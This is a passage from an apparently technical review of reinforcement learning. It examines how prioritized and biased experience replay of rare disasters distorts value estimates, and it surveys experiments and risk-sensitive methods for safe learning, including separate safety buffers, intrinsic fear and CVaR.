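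The rising beta may not fully explain the recovery in the main runs. In one of them, after 41,000 steps, the buffer held 4,953 certain rewards, 47 losing gambles and no winning ones. Once a learner stops gambling, it soon has no wins left to replay, and further training on the losses pulls the gamble's estimated value towards 0, so the learner makes the right choice but its estimate is too low.

A second test, TwoChains, delays the rewards. A safe branch gives a reward of 1 after eleven steps, while a risky branch gives 80 with probability 0.01 after two steps, an average of 0.8. Over all of training, the learner reached a reward in 66% of test episodes with uniform replay and 19% with prioritized replay (standard errors of 5 and 6 points). Because the risky branch almost never gives a reward, these figures roughly match how often the learner took the safe branch. At the end of training,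 the figure was 60% for both kinds of replay, with a standard error of 16 points. The safe branch is only slightly better, and the learner didn't reliably choose it with either kind of replay.

In both tests the learner is too eager to gamble, so they are only indirect evidence about excessive caution. The formula predicts the same exaggeration for a rare loss, but mistaken avoidance could last longer than the mistaken gambling in these tests. A learner that keeps gambling sees more outcomes, which reveal the true odds, while a learner that avoids a road gets no new data from driving on it.

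### Fewer falls, but fewer arrivals

In FrozenLake, a standard test problem, the learner crosses a grid of icy squares to reach a goal, and the episode ends if it falls into a hole. In the version that Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof used, reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, falling into a hole gives −300 and each step gives −0.01. One move in a hundred slips sideways, so walking past a hole is nearly always safe but very occasionally disastrous. The researchers calculated that prioritized replay without importance weights could lower the training target for such a move by as much as 50 points, even on squares that the best policy visits.

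Training ran for 500,000 steps, again with ten seeds, and the results are averages over tests from the last 25,000 steps. The learner reached the goal in 86.3% of episodes with uniform replay (standard error 1.5 points) and 61.7% with prioritized replay (standard error 7.5 points). The average return was 67.7 with uniform replay and 55.7 with prioritized replay. This gap is about 1.4 times its standard error, so the evidence that the prioritized learner had a lower return is much weaker than the evidence that it reached the goal less often.

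The researchers don't discuss how the failed episodes ended, but their averages are enough to estimate it if the return is the plain sum of the rewards. The uniform learner reached the goal in 86.3% of episodes, which earned it an average of 86.3 points per episode. Its return was about 18.6 points lower than that, and nearly all of the difference must come from falling into holes, which loses 300 points each time. It therefore fell in about 6% of episodes and ran out of time in about 8%. The same calculation for the prioritized learner gives falls in about 2% of episodes and time-outs in about 36%. Compared with the uniform learner, per 100 episodes, it gained 1,300 points by falling about 4 fewer times and lost 2,500 by missing the goal about 25 more times.

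This looks like overcaution as defined earlier, since the learner gave up more reward than the avoided danger was worth. It is the most direct evidence of overcaution from oversampling in these experiments, but it is inferred from two averages. A learner that hadn't yet found its way to the goal would also run out of time, whatever it had learned about holes. The prioritized learner did succeed less often, with 15% success over the whole of training against 44% for the uniform one. By the last 25,000 steps, beta was at least 0.97 and the bias in the updates should have nearly disappeared, so the remaining gap may be an after-effect of poor early learning. A record of the routes would help settle the question, because an overcautious learner should avoid squares next to holes even when the best route crosses them.

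### Rare penalties in arcade games

Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof then moved to MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They added rare penalties that leave the average reward unchanged. During training, whenever the learner earned a positive reward *r*, they replaced it with

$$\begin{cases} r - 30 & \text{with probability } 0.02 \\ r + 0.61 & \text{with probability } 0.98 \end{cases}$$

The 2% chance of losing 30 lowers the average reward by 0.6, and the bonus of 0.61 in the other 98% of cases offsets this. The researchers always tested the learner on the original game, so the rare penalties could affect its score only through what it had learned. The table shows the test score averaged over all of training, with standard errors from five seeds.

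| Game | Uniform, original rewards | Prioritized, original rewards | Uniform, rare penalties | Prioritized, rare penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 23.70 ± 0.46 | 22.97 ± 1.34 | 22.07 ± 0.75 | 6.69 ± 0.39 |
| Breakout | 17.23 ± 0.62 | 19.17 ± 0.35 | 13.72 ± 0.14 | 14.69 ± 0.23 |
| Freeway | 52.97 ± 0.15 | 49.80 ± 0.34 | 49.14 ± 0.49 | 1.80 ± 0.10 |
| Seaquest | 32.63 ± 2.11 | 34.02 ± 2.27 | 26.74 ± 1.55 | 2.12 ± 0.12 |
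| SpaceInvaders | 83.39 ± 3.02 | 67.92 ± 3.30 | 73.87 ± 1.72 | 19.62 ± 0.63 |

Uniform and prioritized replay have similar scores in most games with the original rewards. With the rare penalties, the uniform learner loses between 7% and 20% of its score, while the prioritized learner loses between 71% and 96% in four of the five games. The comparison is a good test of brittleness because both learners face the same penalties, which don't change which policy has the highest average reward. The gaps are far too large to be luck, even with only five seeds.

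The previous section's formula suggests one explanation. Take a reward of 1, so that the two outcomes are −29 and 1.61, and suppose the learner estimates only this reward. At alpha = 0.6 and beta = 0.4, the estimate *v* settles where

$$0.02\,(v + 29)^{1.36} = 0.98\,(1.61 - v)^{1.36}$$

which gives *v* ≈ −0.04. A reward worth +1 on average looks slightly worse than nothing, so a learner with this estimate has no reason to seek points and a slight reason to avoid them.

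This is a calculation, not a measurement from the games, and it can't be the whole explanation. The estimate turns positive once beta passes about 0.42, which happens only 4% of the way through the schedule. Halfway through, the formula gives +0.5, which should be enough to make points worth seeking. Out-of-date priorities would make the bias larger and last longer. If the priorities still have the values they had when the estimate was correct, the updates push the estimate towards −0.73, and they keep pushing it below zero until beta reaches about 0.57. But the collapse lowers the average over all of training, so something else probably contributes. The formula also predicts the same bias in Breakout, where prioritized replay did slightly better than uniform replay.

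Learning rates may also have contributed to the collapse. The researchers chose a rate for each game and method on the original games and kept it for the version with penalties. They tried two extra, lower rates for prioritized replay, and the lowest did best in Asterix and Freeway. Retuning on the penalized games might have made the collapse less severe. Within-group selection probably still caused much of it, because a corrected version of prioritized replay, which evens out the draws among transitions that look alike, scored far higher in the same four games.

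The researchers report scores and replay statistics, but they didn't measure whether the learner avoided points. In Freeway, the player scores by crossing a busy road. A score of 1.80 could come from an overcautious learner that stays on the near side because it expects a penalty for crossing, or from one whose noisy training taught it nothing useful. Counting how often the learner starts to cross and turns back would help tell them apart. For now, the result is strong evidence that prioritized replay can be brittle, but only weak evidence that it makes a learner overcautious.

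### Earlier experiments with noise

In 2024, Panahi and colleagues tested prioritized replay with noisy rewards by adding lopsided noise with an average of zero to the reward at the end of their row of 50 states. They tuned every method and ran each one 30 times. The simplified version of prioritized replay, which has no importance weights, did badly, while the full 2015 algorithm did well. This fits the formula, which predicts less bias with stronger correction, although the full algorithm also differs in other ways, such as its lower alpha.

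They also proposed a priority that responds less to noise. Their expected-error version keeps a running estimate *h* of the average TD error for each state, or for each state and action when the learner chooses its own actions:

$$h(s,a) \leftarrow h(s,a) + \eta\,[\delta - h(s,a)]$$

The priority is the size of *h* instead of the size of the latest error. Once the value estimate for the road is correct, the errors average to zero, so the accident no longer has high priority. Before then, every drive on the road has the same average error, so the accident gets no more priority than an uneventful drive if the stored priorities are up to date. This largely removes within-group selection while still directing training to places where the estimate is wrong.

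The expected-error version did better than the simplified one in the noisy chain but was less robust than the full algorithm. With a neural network, it was generally worse than uniform replay at estimating values, and it only matched uniform replay on standard control problems. Panahi and colleagues concluded that noise isn't the main reason prioritized replay fails to beat uniform replay. They also found that overestimates near the reward can spread through a network even without noise.

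Better value estimates didn't reliably produce better choices either. When the learner had to choose its own actions along the chain and used a table, uniform replay did better than the simplified and expected-error versions of prioritized replay and about as well as the full algorithm. With a network, 50 runs per method weren't enough to tell the methods apart. The researchers also ran each method 100 times on four control problems, and no prioritized version learned faster than uniform replay.

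One of the four, Cliffworld, includes a large penalty for stepping off a cliff. The average results were similar, but separate plots of all 100 runs showed that the uniform learner sometimes collapsed late in training. The prioritized learners collapsed less, and those with expected-error priorities looked steadiest. In the usual version of Cliffworld, stepping off the edge always leads to the same fall, so replaying falls more often is between-group allocation, which doesn't exaggerate the penalty. The result is therefore consistent with the collapse in MinAtar. However, it is based on looking at plots, and we can infer little from it about caution because the researchers didn't report how far from the edge each learner walked.

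Carrasco-Davis and colleagues tested prioritized replay in a gridworld with very noisy rewards early on and a large, certain reward at the end. It drew far too many transitions from the noisy squares but still learned faster than uniform replay across 300 seeds. In a companion test, the learner estimated the values of five options that all had an average reward of 2, some with much more noise than others. Prioritized replay again oversampled the noisiest option, at the expense of the least noisy one. The noise was symmetrical, so the extra draws wasted training without pushing the estimate up or down. Rare disasters are different because all the large surprises are in the same direction.

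### Comparisons on ordinary tasks

Most recent comparisons don't include a rare disaster, so they can show whether prioritized replay is useful in general, but not whether it makes learners overestimate a danger.

Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest comparisons of prioritized and uniform replay in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*. On 29 tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, the two performed about equally well. When a single learner trained on 20 such tasks at once, prioritized replay did modestly better but took substantially more computing time. Its advantage also tended to grow when the learner replayed fewer transitions for each new step, since uniform replay may then miss useful ones. Lorasdagi, Cicek and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks*, compared the two methods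 on six robot-control tasks, and neither was better on all of them. Both results agree with Panahi and colleagues' finding that prioritized replay gives no consistent gain.

Other results clearly favour prioritized replay. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) reports that prioritized replay raised the success rate from 20% to 76% on a maze where the learner must find a key and open a door, and from 44% to 62% on a second task, with five seeds each. The maze resembles the Blind Cliffwalk, where success is rare but the same moves always lead to it, whereas winning the gamble depends on chance.

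Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores*, separated rare situations from rare outcomes. They replayed transitions more often when the situation was unusual compared with the rest of the buffer, and left the reward out of the priority score so that surprising outcomes wouldn't be replayed more often. On a simulated arm that pushes an object around an obstacle, this raised success in the rare situations from 49% to 69%, compared with 74% for a version that knew in advance which situations were rare. Full importance weights cancelled the benefit, and training then matched uniform replay. The weights that keep a learner from exaggerating a rare outcome can therefore also remove the help that oversampling gives in rare situations.

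These results contradict the claim that replaying surprising experience usually harms a learner. They don't contradict the collapse in MinAtar, because none of the experiments tested an ordinary action that in rare cases leads to a large loss.

### Restarting from past crashes

Another way to rehearse disasters is to send the learner back to situations that led to them. Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, tried this with a simulated car that had to reach a target without hitting the boundaries or another moving vehicle. The reward was +1 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision. The car still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of training steps. They suspected forgetting, because the learner has fewer crashes to train on as its policy improves.

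The researchers stored the starting state of every episode that ended with a negative reward. Each new episode then had a fixed probability of starting from one of these states instead of a random one. The value estimates changed noticeably, and they write that the car navigated "more cautiously". The average reward per episode didn't improve.

This procedure changes where episodes start, whereas prioritized replay changes which stored transitions the learner draws. After a restart, the car drives again and may well avoid the crash, so the learner sees fresh outcomes. The learner trains more on difficult starting positions, which is closer to between-group allocation. A possible exception involves the car's steering and throttle sensitivity, which the simulator changed from episode to episode and the learner couldn't observe directly. If the stored states included these settings, restarts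 would favour cars that were hard to control, and the learner could come to overestimate how common such cars are.

This is the only one of these experiments that explicitly reports increased caution, in its description of how the car drove. But Ferguson and Law give no crash rates, speeds or distances from obstacles, and their only evidence about the value estimates is a single pair of images. They also don't report a loss of reward. If the car drove more carefully and earned the same reward, it wasn't overcautious, at least for an objective that counts only average reward.

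A learner can also become too cautious without extra rehearsal of disasters. Before Ferguson and Law introduced the restarts, one of the other algorithms they tried on the same task learned to keep the car still. Similarly, an agent in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) stopped moving when its designers set a very strict limit on safety violations. An experiment on oversampling therefore needs a comparison learner that differs only in its replay, and a direct measure of what each learner avoids.

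## What goes wrong when disasters are rehearsed too little?

If a buffer holds one disaster for every 10,000 transitions, a uniform batch of 32 contains a disaster with probability 1 − 0.9999³², or about 0.3%, so the learner trains on roughly 300 batches between rehearsals. If the disaster carries a penalty of 10,000 and every other transition carries none, the average penalty per transition is 1, the same as on the road. But the average within a batch is 0 in nearly every batch and over 300 in the rest. Prioritized replay with alpha at 0.6 would put the disaster in about 55% of batches if its TD error is 10,000 and every other transition's is 1.

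Long gaps between replays of a disaster do little harm when the learner stores its value estimates in a table. In a neural network, though, training on other states during the gap shifts the disaster's estimated value. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, where "catastrophic" describes the network's loss of what it had learned, not the disaster itself.

The gaps also grow as the learner improves. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on the video game Pong and counted it as a catastrophe when the paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. At first, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to stay away, and only about one in 100,000 was. A buffer of a million transitions would hold about 6,000 catastrophes at the first rate and 10 at the second. The share of uniformly sampled batches containing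 at least one would fall from 18% to 0.03%. After a million steps without a catastrophe, the buffer would hold none.

### Forgetting in Pong

A person watched the Pong agent for about four hours and blocked every move into the forbidden zone. Saunders and colleagues then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person and take over. They also trained a comparison agent that nothing blocked after the first phase. This agent received a penalty for entering the zone that was larger than all the reward it could earn in a game, so entering was never worthwhile. It learned to avoid the zone most of the time, but its rate of catastrophes seemed to level off above zero.

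To find out why, the researchers counted how often the blocked agent still tried to enter the zone. One possible cause was that the agent picks some actions at random, so they also tested a version that always took its top-rated action. They tested each version with learning switched on and with it switched off. The table shows attempts per episode, with standard errors.

| | Learning on | Learning off |
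|---|---|---|
| Picks actions partly at random | 0.012 ± 0.004 | 0.003 ± 0.001 |
| Always takes the top-rated action | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0 |

While the agent was still learning, it kept attempting catastrophic actions even after the randomness was removed. Switching off learning nearly stopped the attempts, and removing the randomness as well ended them. The problem therefore came from continued training, and the natural explanation is that the agent forgot the danger. Long after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept swinging between one in a billion and 0.3. When the probability was high, the agent would soon try the action again, receive the penalty and relearn the danger.

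These are small game-playing agents from 2017, and the Pong agent used A3C, which trains on recent steps and has no replay buffer. Its results show what happens without rehearsal, but not how much rehearsal would have been enough. A second agent, which played Space Invaders, had a buffer of a million transitions. In the unblocked version, it also kept causing catastrophes by shooting its own defensive barriers. But its rewards were clipped to +1 or −1, so the penalty for a catastrophe was no larger than one ordinary reward, and causing one may sometimes have been worth it.

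The Blocker avoided the problem because it didn't depend on the agent's memory. With it in place, the agents had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, and deaths in Road Runner fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. But the Blocker also needed examples of danger, which take much longer to collect once an agent is competent. For Pong, it was trained on 120 labelled catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues estimate that collecting these from an agent that already avoided the zone would have taken 110 days of human labour instead of four hours.

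### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) reports the same cycle in learners that do have a replay buffer. In its toy problem, Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. A DQN soon learned to stop short of the edge. With further training, it switched to always walking uphill and kept falling off periodically. In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, failures settled at a constant rate.

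Their remedy adds a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the states within this radius into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer. Episodes without a catastrophe add only to the safe buffer. The fear model trains on batches drawn half from each, however rare catastrophes have become. The prediction *F* then enters the DQN's target as a penalty. Without discounting, the target is

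$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. "Fear" is only a name for this number.

In Adventure Seeker, every learner with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. The fear model also far outperformed the plain DQN in Cart-Pole, but with a short fear radius, some runs survived for millions of steps and others failed often. In the runs that failed often, the model detected danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In the Atari game Asteroids, the learner had fewer catastrophes and earned more reward. In Seaquest, it earned more reward but lost lives about as often as before, so the fear penalty doesn't guarantee safer behaviour.

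Lipton and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of sampling catastrophic states more often when updating the learner, but it did no better than the plain DQN. Although they give no figures, this is their most direct test of plain oversampling, and it counts against the idea that replaying disasters is enough. This may be because, as the Cart-Pole runs suggest, the learner has to remember the states from which it can still avoid a catastrophe, and those may come many steps earlier.

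The penalty can distort what the learner values, because it is added to the reward the catastrophe already takes away. Lipton and colleagues proved that a learner that is optimal under the penalized reward loses at most λε in average reward, provided that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. With ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step for the λ of 0.5 they used for Atari, and at most 0.4 for the λ of 40 they used for Adventure Seeker.

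The guarantee is useful when the best policy stays well away from danger. It gives little protection on the road, where the best policy carries a small risk every morning. ε is close to 1 there, and a large enough λ would make the learner take the detour permanently. Training on equal shares of dangerous and safe examples can also make *F* too high, which increases the penalty.

### Failures too rare to find by chance

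Neither a learner nor its designers can rehearse a failure they have never seen. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stay standing. Training took just under 300,000 episodes, and the typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testers who ran it from random starting positions would need about 330,000 episodes, more than training took, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

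Measuring a failure rate takes far longer than seeing one failure. If failures have probability *p*, the relative error of an estimate from *n* random episodes is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within about 10% would take some 11 million episodes. The researchers also tried to rank 50 versions of the humanoid by reliability. After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 had never failed, so the researchers couldn't rank those 36 against each other.

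The researchers solved this by training a network on the falls of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which fell more often and for related reasons. The network learned which starting positions were dangerous. Testing the finished agent from those positions found a failure after a median of 33 episodes instead of 110,000. For a simulated racing car, the median dropped from 1,000 to 5.

To estimate the failure rate, the method draws dangerous starting positions more often and weights each result by the position's true probability divided by its probability under the new sampling. The estimate is then right on average, as long as every position that can lead to failure has some chance of being drawn. A poor danger predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. For the humanoid, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 15,000 episodes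 with this method and 510,000 with random sampling. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended this weighted sampling to the choices made at every step of an episode.

Uesato and colleagues also tested the finished agents from the starting positions that had led to failures in training, beginning with the most recent. This resembles rehearsing past disasters. For the humanoid, the researchers typically found a failure this way after about 10,000 episodes. But one of the five humanoid agents had learned to handle every stored failure and still fell from other positions, so they had to go back to random testing for that agent. Replaying old disasters can keep a learner from repeating them, but may not prepare it for new ones.

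These figures describe direct counting, and a learner that uses TD errors can sometimes do much better. Cheng and Weare (2024) proved this in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* for a least-squares form of TD learning in systems with a finite number of states. They show cases where the data needed grow exponentially with the number of states for direct counting but only polynomially for TD learning. TD learning needs less data in these cases because it estimates a rare event through the steps that lead to it. If a crash takes several mishaps in a row, the learner can combine what it knows about each mishap without having seen many complete crashes. This wouldn't help on the road, where the accident happens in a single step.

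### Frequent disasters, correct values

The methods of Uesato and colleagues measure how often an agent fails. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, had already applied the same principle to value estimates. They assumed a simulator in which designers can set how often a rare event occurs, such as a broken network link or a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. The true probability is ε, and the simulator uses a higher one, $\hat\varepsilon$. The learner multiplies each update target by

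$$w = \frac{\varepsilon}{\hat\varepsilon} \text{ after a rare event}, \qquad w = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\hat\varepsilon} \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose the learner always takes the road in a simulation to estimate the value of doing so. The true accident rate is 1%.

| Simulated accident rate | Weighted cost of an accident | Weighted cost of an uneventful drive | Average | Typical swing per drive |
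|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0 | 1 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

A learner that crashes on 99% of its practice drives still estimates the average cost correctly, with about a hundredth of the noise it would have at the true accident rate. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 9,900 drives at the true rate, 100 at a crash rate of 50%, and one at 99%.

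Simulating too many accidents brings the noise back. If each uneventful drive costs 0.5 in fuel, then at a simulated accident rate of 99%, the rare uneventful drive has a weight of 99 and counts as 49.5. Frank and colleagues' algorithm therefore adjusts the accident rate as it learns, until the rate matches the share of the total cost that comes from rare events. Here accidents contribute 1 to the average cost and fuel contributes 0.495, so the best rate is about 67%. At that rate, both kinds of drive have a weighted cost of about 1.5, the true average, so chance no longer affects the result.

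Frank and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the correct values when they are stored in a table, and that they also converge with linear approximation. But the method needs the true probability of the rare event. If designers believe the accident rate is 2% when it is 1%, the learner will estimate the road's penalty as 2. The method also assumes that rare events happen regardless of what the learner does, which suits a broken network link better than a crash caused by bad driving. It evaluates a fixed policy instead of finding a better one. *FIRE* (2022) uses the same weights in Q-learning, for a system that moves computing services between servers that occasionally fail.

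Unlike prioritized replay, Frank and colleagues' method isn't limited to the accidents in a buffer, because the simulator keeps producing new ones.

### Separate buffers in recent safety work

Recent systems often keep dangerous experience in a separate buffer. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with a safety critic that predicts whether the robot will stay upright over the next few steps. Transitions that lead to a fall go into an unsafe buffer, which supplies 80% of every training batch. They explain that falls become rare as the robot improves, so a critic trained on an ordinary mixture would forget them. Saunders and colleagues ran into the same problem.

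The oversampling affects only the safety critic. The robot learns to walk with PPO, which uses fresh experience, so PPO's estimates of future reward don't train on the altered mixture. The critic corrects actions that it predicts will make the robot less safe. The full system stayed upright more often than ordinary PPO under noise and sudden pushes. Ju and colleagues varied how far ahead the critic predicts and whether it takes the action as an input, but they didn't compare using two buffers with using one.

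*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) draws more of each training batch from a separate buffer of rescues as the system gets closer to its safety limits. The rescues come from a controller based on a physical model, which takes over when the learner gets near a limit. For a simulated robot in rough terrain, the buffer's share of the batch stayed at around 5%. In a cart-pole test, it started at 10% and reached 100% when the safety measure was still less than a tenth of the way to its limit. The buffer contains near misses and successful recoveries, so the extra draws teach the learner more about getting out of trouble than about how bad a disaster is.

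Mao and colleagues compared this scheme with a single buffer. They trained two cart-pole learners in a setting where a difficult situation made up 10% of experience, then tested both in that situation without the backup controller. The learner with separate buffers kept the system within its safety limits more reliably, judging by plots of its movements from five starting points. They also plot the rewards but don't report how often either learner broke the limits. Because they tested only the difficult situation, the comparison can't show whether the extra practice made the learner perform worse in the other 90%.

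*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier system that draws equally from safe and unsafe buffers and uses importance weights to correct the bias. Xu and colleagues credit the split with reducing catastrophes in one of their comparison learners. But that learner also had a Blocker that replaced dangerous actions, and the learner it outperformed had neither the split nor a Blocker, so either could explain the difference.

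None of these three papers reports both violation rates and task reward for learners that differ only in their buffers. Separate buffers are a sensible response to forgetting, but it is still unclear how much safety they add by themselves and how much they reduce task reward.

### Keeping the benefits without the bias

Oversampling disasters can help designers find failures, help a learner remember them and reduce the noise in estimates of how bad they are, all without giving the disasters a wrong value. Uesato and colleagues' tests find failures thousands of times faster and still estimate the failure rate without bias. Frank and colleagues' learner can crash on most of its practice drives and still estimate the road's value correctly.

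A buffer that never discards disasters soon contains too many of them. Suppose a learner has driven the road 10,000 times and had 100 accidents. It keeps all 100 but only the latest 1,000 uneventful drives. Accidents now make up 9.1% of the buffer, though they happened on only 1% of drives, and uniform replay with squared loss would estimate the road's average penalty at 9.1. The importance weights from prioritized replay wouldn't correct this, because they only restore the buffer's average.

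The learner can fix this by counting the drives it discards. It kept 1,000 of its 9,900 uneventful drives, so each one it kept should count as 9.9 drives in the average. With those weights, the estimated cost is 1, as long as the road hasn't become safer since the old accidents.

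## Can biased replay be used on purpose to teach caution?

Some designers would accept a certain loss of 2 every morning to avoid a 1% chance of losing 100. A learner that overestimates the average loss on the road would suit them, because it takes the detour. In *Replay For Safety*, Szlak and Shamir propose biasing replay deliberately to produce this caution. Their learner runs ordinary Q-learning with ordinary rewards, and becomes cautious only because the replay rule changes which outcomes it trains on.

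### A solution to a different problem

In their algorithm, a fraction ρ of updates use stored transitions and the rest use fresh steps in the environment. For one action in one state, let *q(o)* be the true probability of outcome *o*, meaning a particular reward and next state. Let *w(o)* be the probability that a replay draws this action with this outcome, and let *W* be the sum of *w(o)* over the action's outcomes. The learner then trains on outcome *o* with probability

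$$\tilde q(o) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,q(o) + \rho\,w(o)}{(1-\rho) + \rho\,W}$$

Suppose half of all updates are replays, and every replay is of an accident on the road. Then ρ is 0.5, *W* is 1, and accidents make up 50.5% of the updates for the road. Its estimated value settles at −50.5, which would be correct if 50.5% of drives on it ended in an accident.

Szlak and Shamir proved that Q-learning with a table converges to the optimal values of this altered problem. Their theorem requires the replay probabilities to settle at fixed values. Ordinary prioritized replay may not meet this requirement, since its priorities change with the value estimates. The learner must also keep trying every action in every state it keeps visiting, even as it comes to choose its top-rated action nearly all the time. The learning rates must have an infinite sum, but the sum of their squares must be finite. *An Introduction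 to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists the same change in apparent probabilities as a disadvantage of prioritized replay.

The proof treats every action as if the learner took it at every real step. If the learner takes an action at only a fraction *d* of real steps, 1 − ρ in the formula should be (1 − ρ)*d*, and replay has more influence than the theorem implies. Suppose two learners with the same settings face the same road, and only 0.5% of their updates are replays, all of them accidents on that road. A learner that drives the road every morning values it at about −1.5 and keeps driving it. A learner that usually takes the detour, and tries the road on 5% of mornings, values it at about −10 and stays away.

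### Replaying the worst outcomes most

The replay rule that Szlak and Shamir propose has two main factors:

$$w(o) = \frac{\text{variance of this action's reward}}{\text{sum of reward variances over all actions}} \times \frac{e^{-cr}}{\sum_{r'} e^{-cr'}}$$

Here *r* is the reward in outcome *o*, and the sum in the second factor runs over the distinct rewards the learner has received from the action. If several next states had the same reward, they share its probability equally. The first factor, between-group allocation, gives more replays to actions with unpredictable rewards. The second, within-group selection, favours the lowest rewards. Both depend only on the rewards received, so they settle as data accumulate and the theorem applies.

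The setting *c* controls how strongly the rule favours bad outcomes. Szlak and Shamir used 5, which gives an accident e⁵⁰⁰ times the weight of an uneventful drive, so virtually every replay of the road is an accident.

The second factor counts each different reward once, however often it occurred. If the accident rate fell from 1% to one in a million, every replay of the road would still be an accident. With half of updates coming from replay, the estimate would rise only from −50.5 to −50.0.

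Szlak and Shamir also worked out when this changes the learner's choice, for a problem in which one action accounts for nearly all the reward variance. In the road example, the learner switches to the detour when the true gap between the two actions is smaller than ρ times the distance from the road's average to its worst outcome. The gap is 1 and the distance is 99, so the switch happens once replays exceed about 1% of updates.

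### Two small grids

Szlak and Shamir tested the rule on two grids, with half of all updates coming from replay. In the first grid, some moves give a reward of +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4. Reaching the goal gives +150, and every other move gives −1. Ordinary Q-learning took the shortest route, which included the risky moves, while the learner with biased replay took a route that avoided them.

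Each gamble is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = +20 on average, so replacing one with an ordinary move gives up 21. The learner that goes around the gambles is overcautious if the objective is average reward, but it is doing what the designers want if they would refuse a 40% chance of losing 100 even with a 60% chance of gaining 100. Szlak and Shamir describe the sacrifice as slight, but they show only the routes, not average rewards.

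The second grid has a cliff. The reward is −12 for falling off, +10 for reaching the goal, and −1 for every other move. Moves fail 10% of the time and send the learner in a random direction, except that moves into the goal always succeed. The ordinary Q-learner walked along the edge, while the learner with biased replay kept further away.

Caution sacrifices little reward in this grid. Staying one column further from the edge takes two extra moves, which lowers the return by 2, and walking along the edge loses about the same amount to falls on average. This estimate assumes that a fall ends the episode, slips are equally likely in all four directions and there is no discounting. The result shows that biased replay can steer a learner away from a drop, but it hardly tests whether the learner gives up too much reward for safety.

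The cliff example also shows that variance can be a poor sign of danger. Under those assumptions about slips, deliberately stepping off the edge has a reward variance of about 8.4, because the move sometimes fails and the learner survives. Stepping along the edge has a variance of about 2.9. The rule therefore replays the step off the edge nearly three times as often as the step along it, even though the learner already has strong reason to avoid stepping off.

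### Explicit ways to make a learner cautious

*Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Neuneier and Mihatsch, 1998) presents a rule that multiplies positive TD errors (good surprises) by 1 − κ and negative ones (bad surprises) by 1 + κ, where κ is a setting between −1 and 1. At κ = 0.5, a bad surprise counts three times as much as a good one of the same size. In the road example, the learned cost *x* settles where 0.01 × 1.5 × (100 − *x*) = 0.99 × 0.5 × *x*, which gives 2.9.

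They proved that the rule converges when values are stored in a table, and tested it on an artificial stock market where the price tends to rise but a crash becomes more likely as it rises. The learner bought stocks in fewer situations as κ increased. In 10,000 simulated runs per setting, starting from a risky point, learners with κ at 0.2 and 0.4 had similar gains to an ordinary learner and fewer losses.

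A worst-case criterion judges each action by the worst result that could follow. *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Heger, 1994) introduced a version of Q-learning that minimizes the worst-case total cost. On the road, that cost is 100 no matter how rare accidents are, so the learner would accept a cost of 99 every morning to avoid a one-in-a-million accident. In Neuneier and Mihatsch's stock market, an investor using this criterion never buys stocks, because the price can always fall.

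Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction of outcomes. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, define it with an integral. For the worst fraction *f* it is

$$\text{CVaR} = \frac{1}{f}\int_{1-f}^{1} q_u\,du$$

where $q_u$ is the smallest cost that at least a fraction *u* of outcomes don't exceed. The worst 5% of drives consist of the 1% with accidents and another 4% that cost nothing, so the result is (0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 0) / 0.05 = 20. A common shortcut averages all costs at or above the threshold $q_{0.95}$. It fails here because the threshold is 0, so the shortcut includes every drive and gives 1.

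Changing *f* moves the learner smoothly between the other criteria. As *f* falls from 100% to 1%, the road's cost rises from its average, 1, to its worst case, 100. The learner prefers the road to the detour only if *f* is above 50%.

The table compares these criteria with biased replay. It uses the theorem's formula for biased replay, assuming that half of all updates come from replay and that the action in question accounts for all the variance. The worst-case row includes bad luck in rewards as well as in next states.

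| Criterion | Road, 1% accidents | Road, 0.1% accidents | Gamble on ±100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −1 | −0.1 | +20 |
| Unequal errors, κ = 0.5 | −2.9 | −0.3 | −33 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −20 | −2 | −100 |
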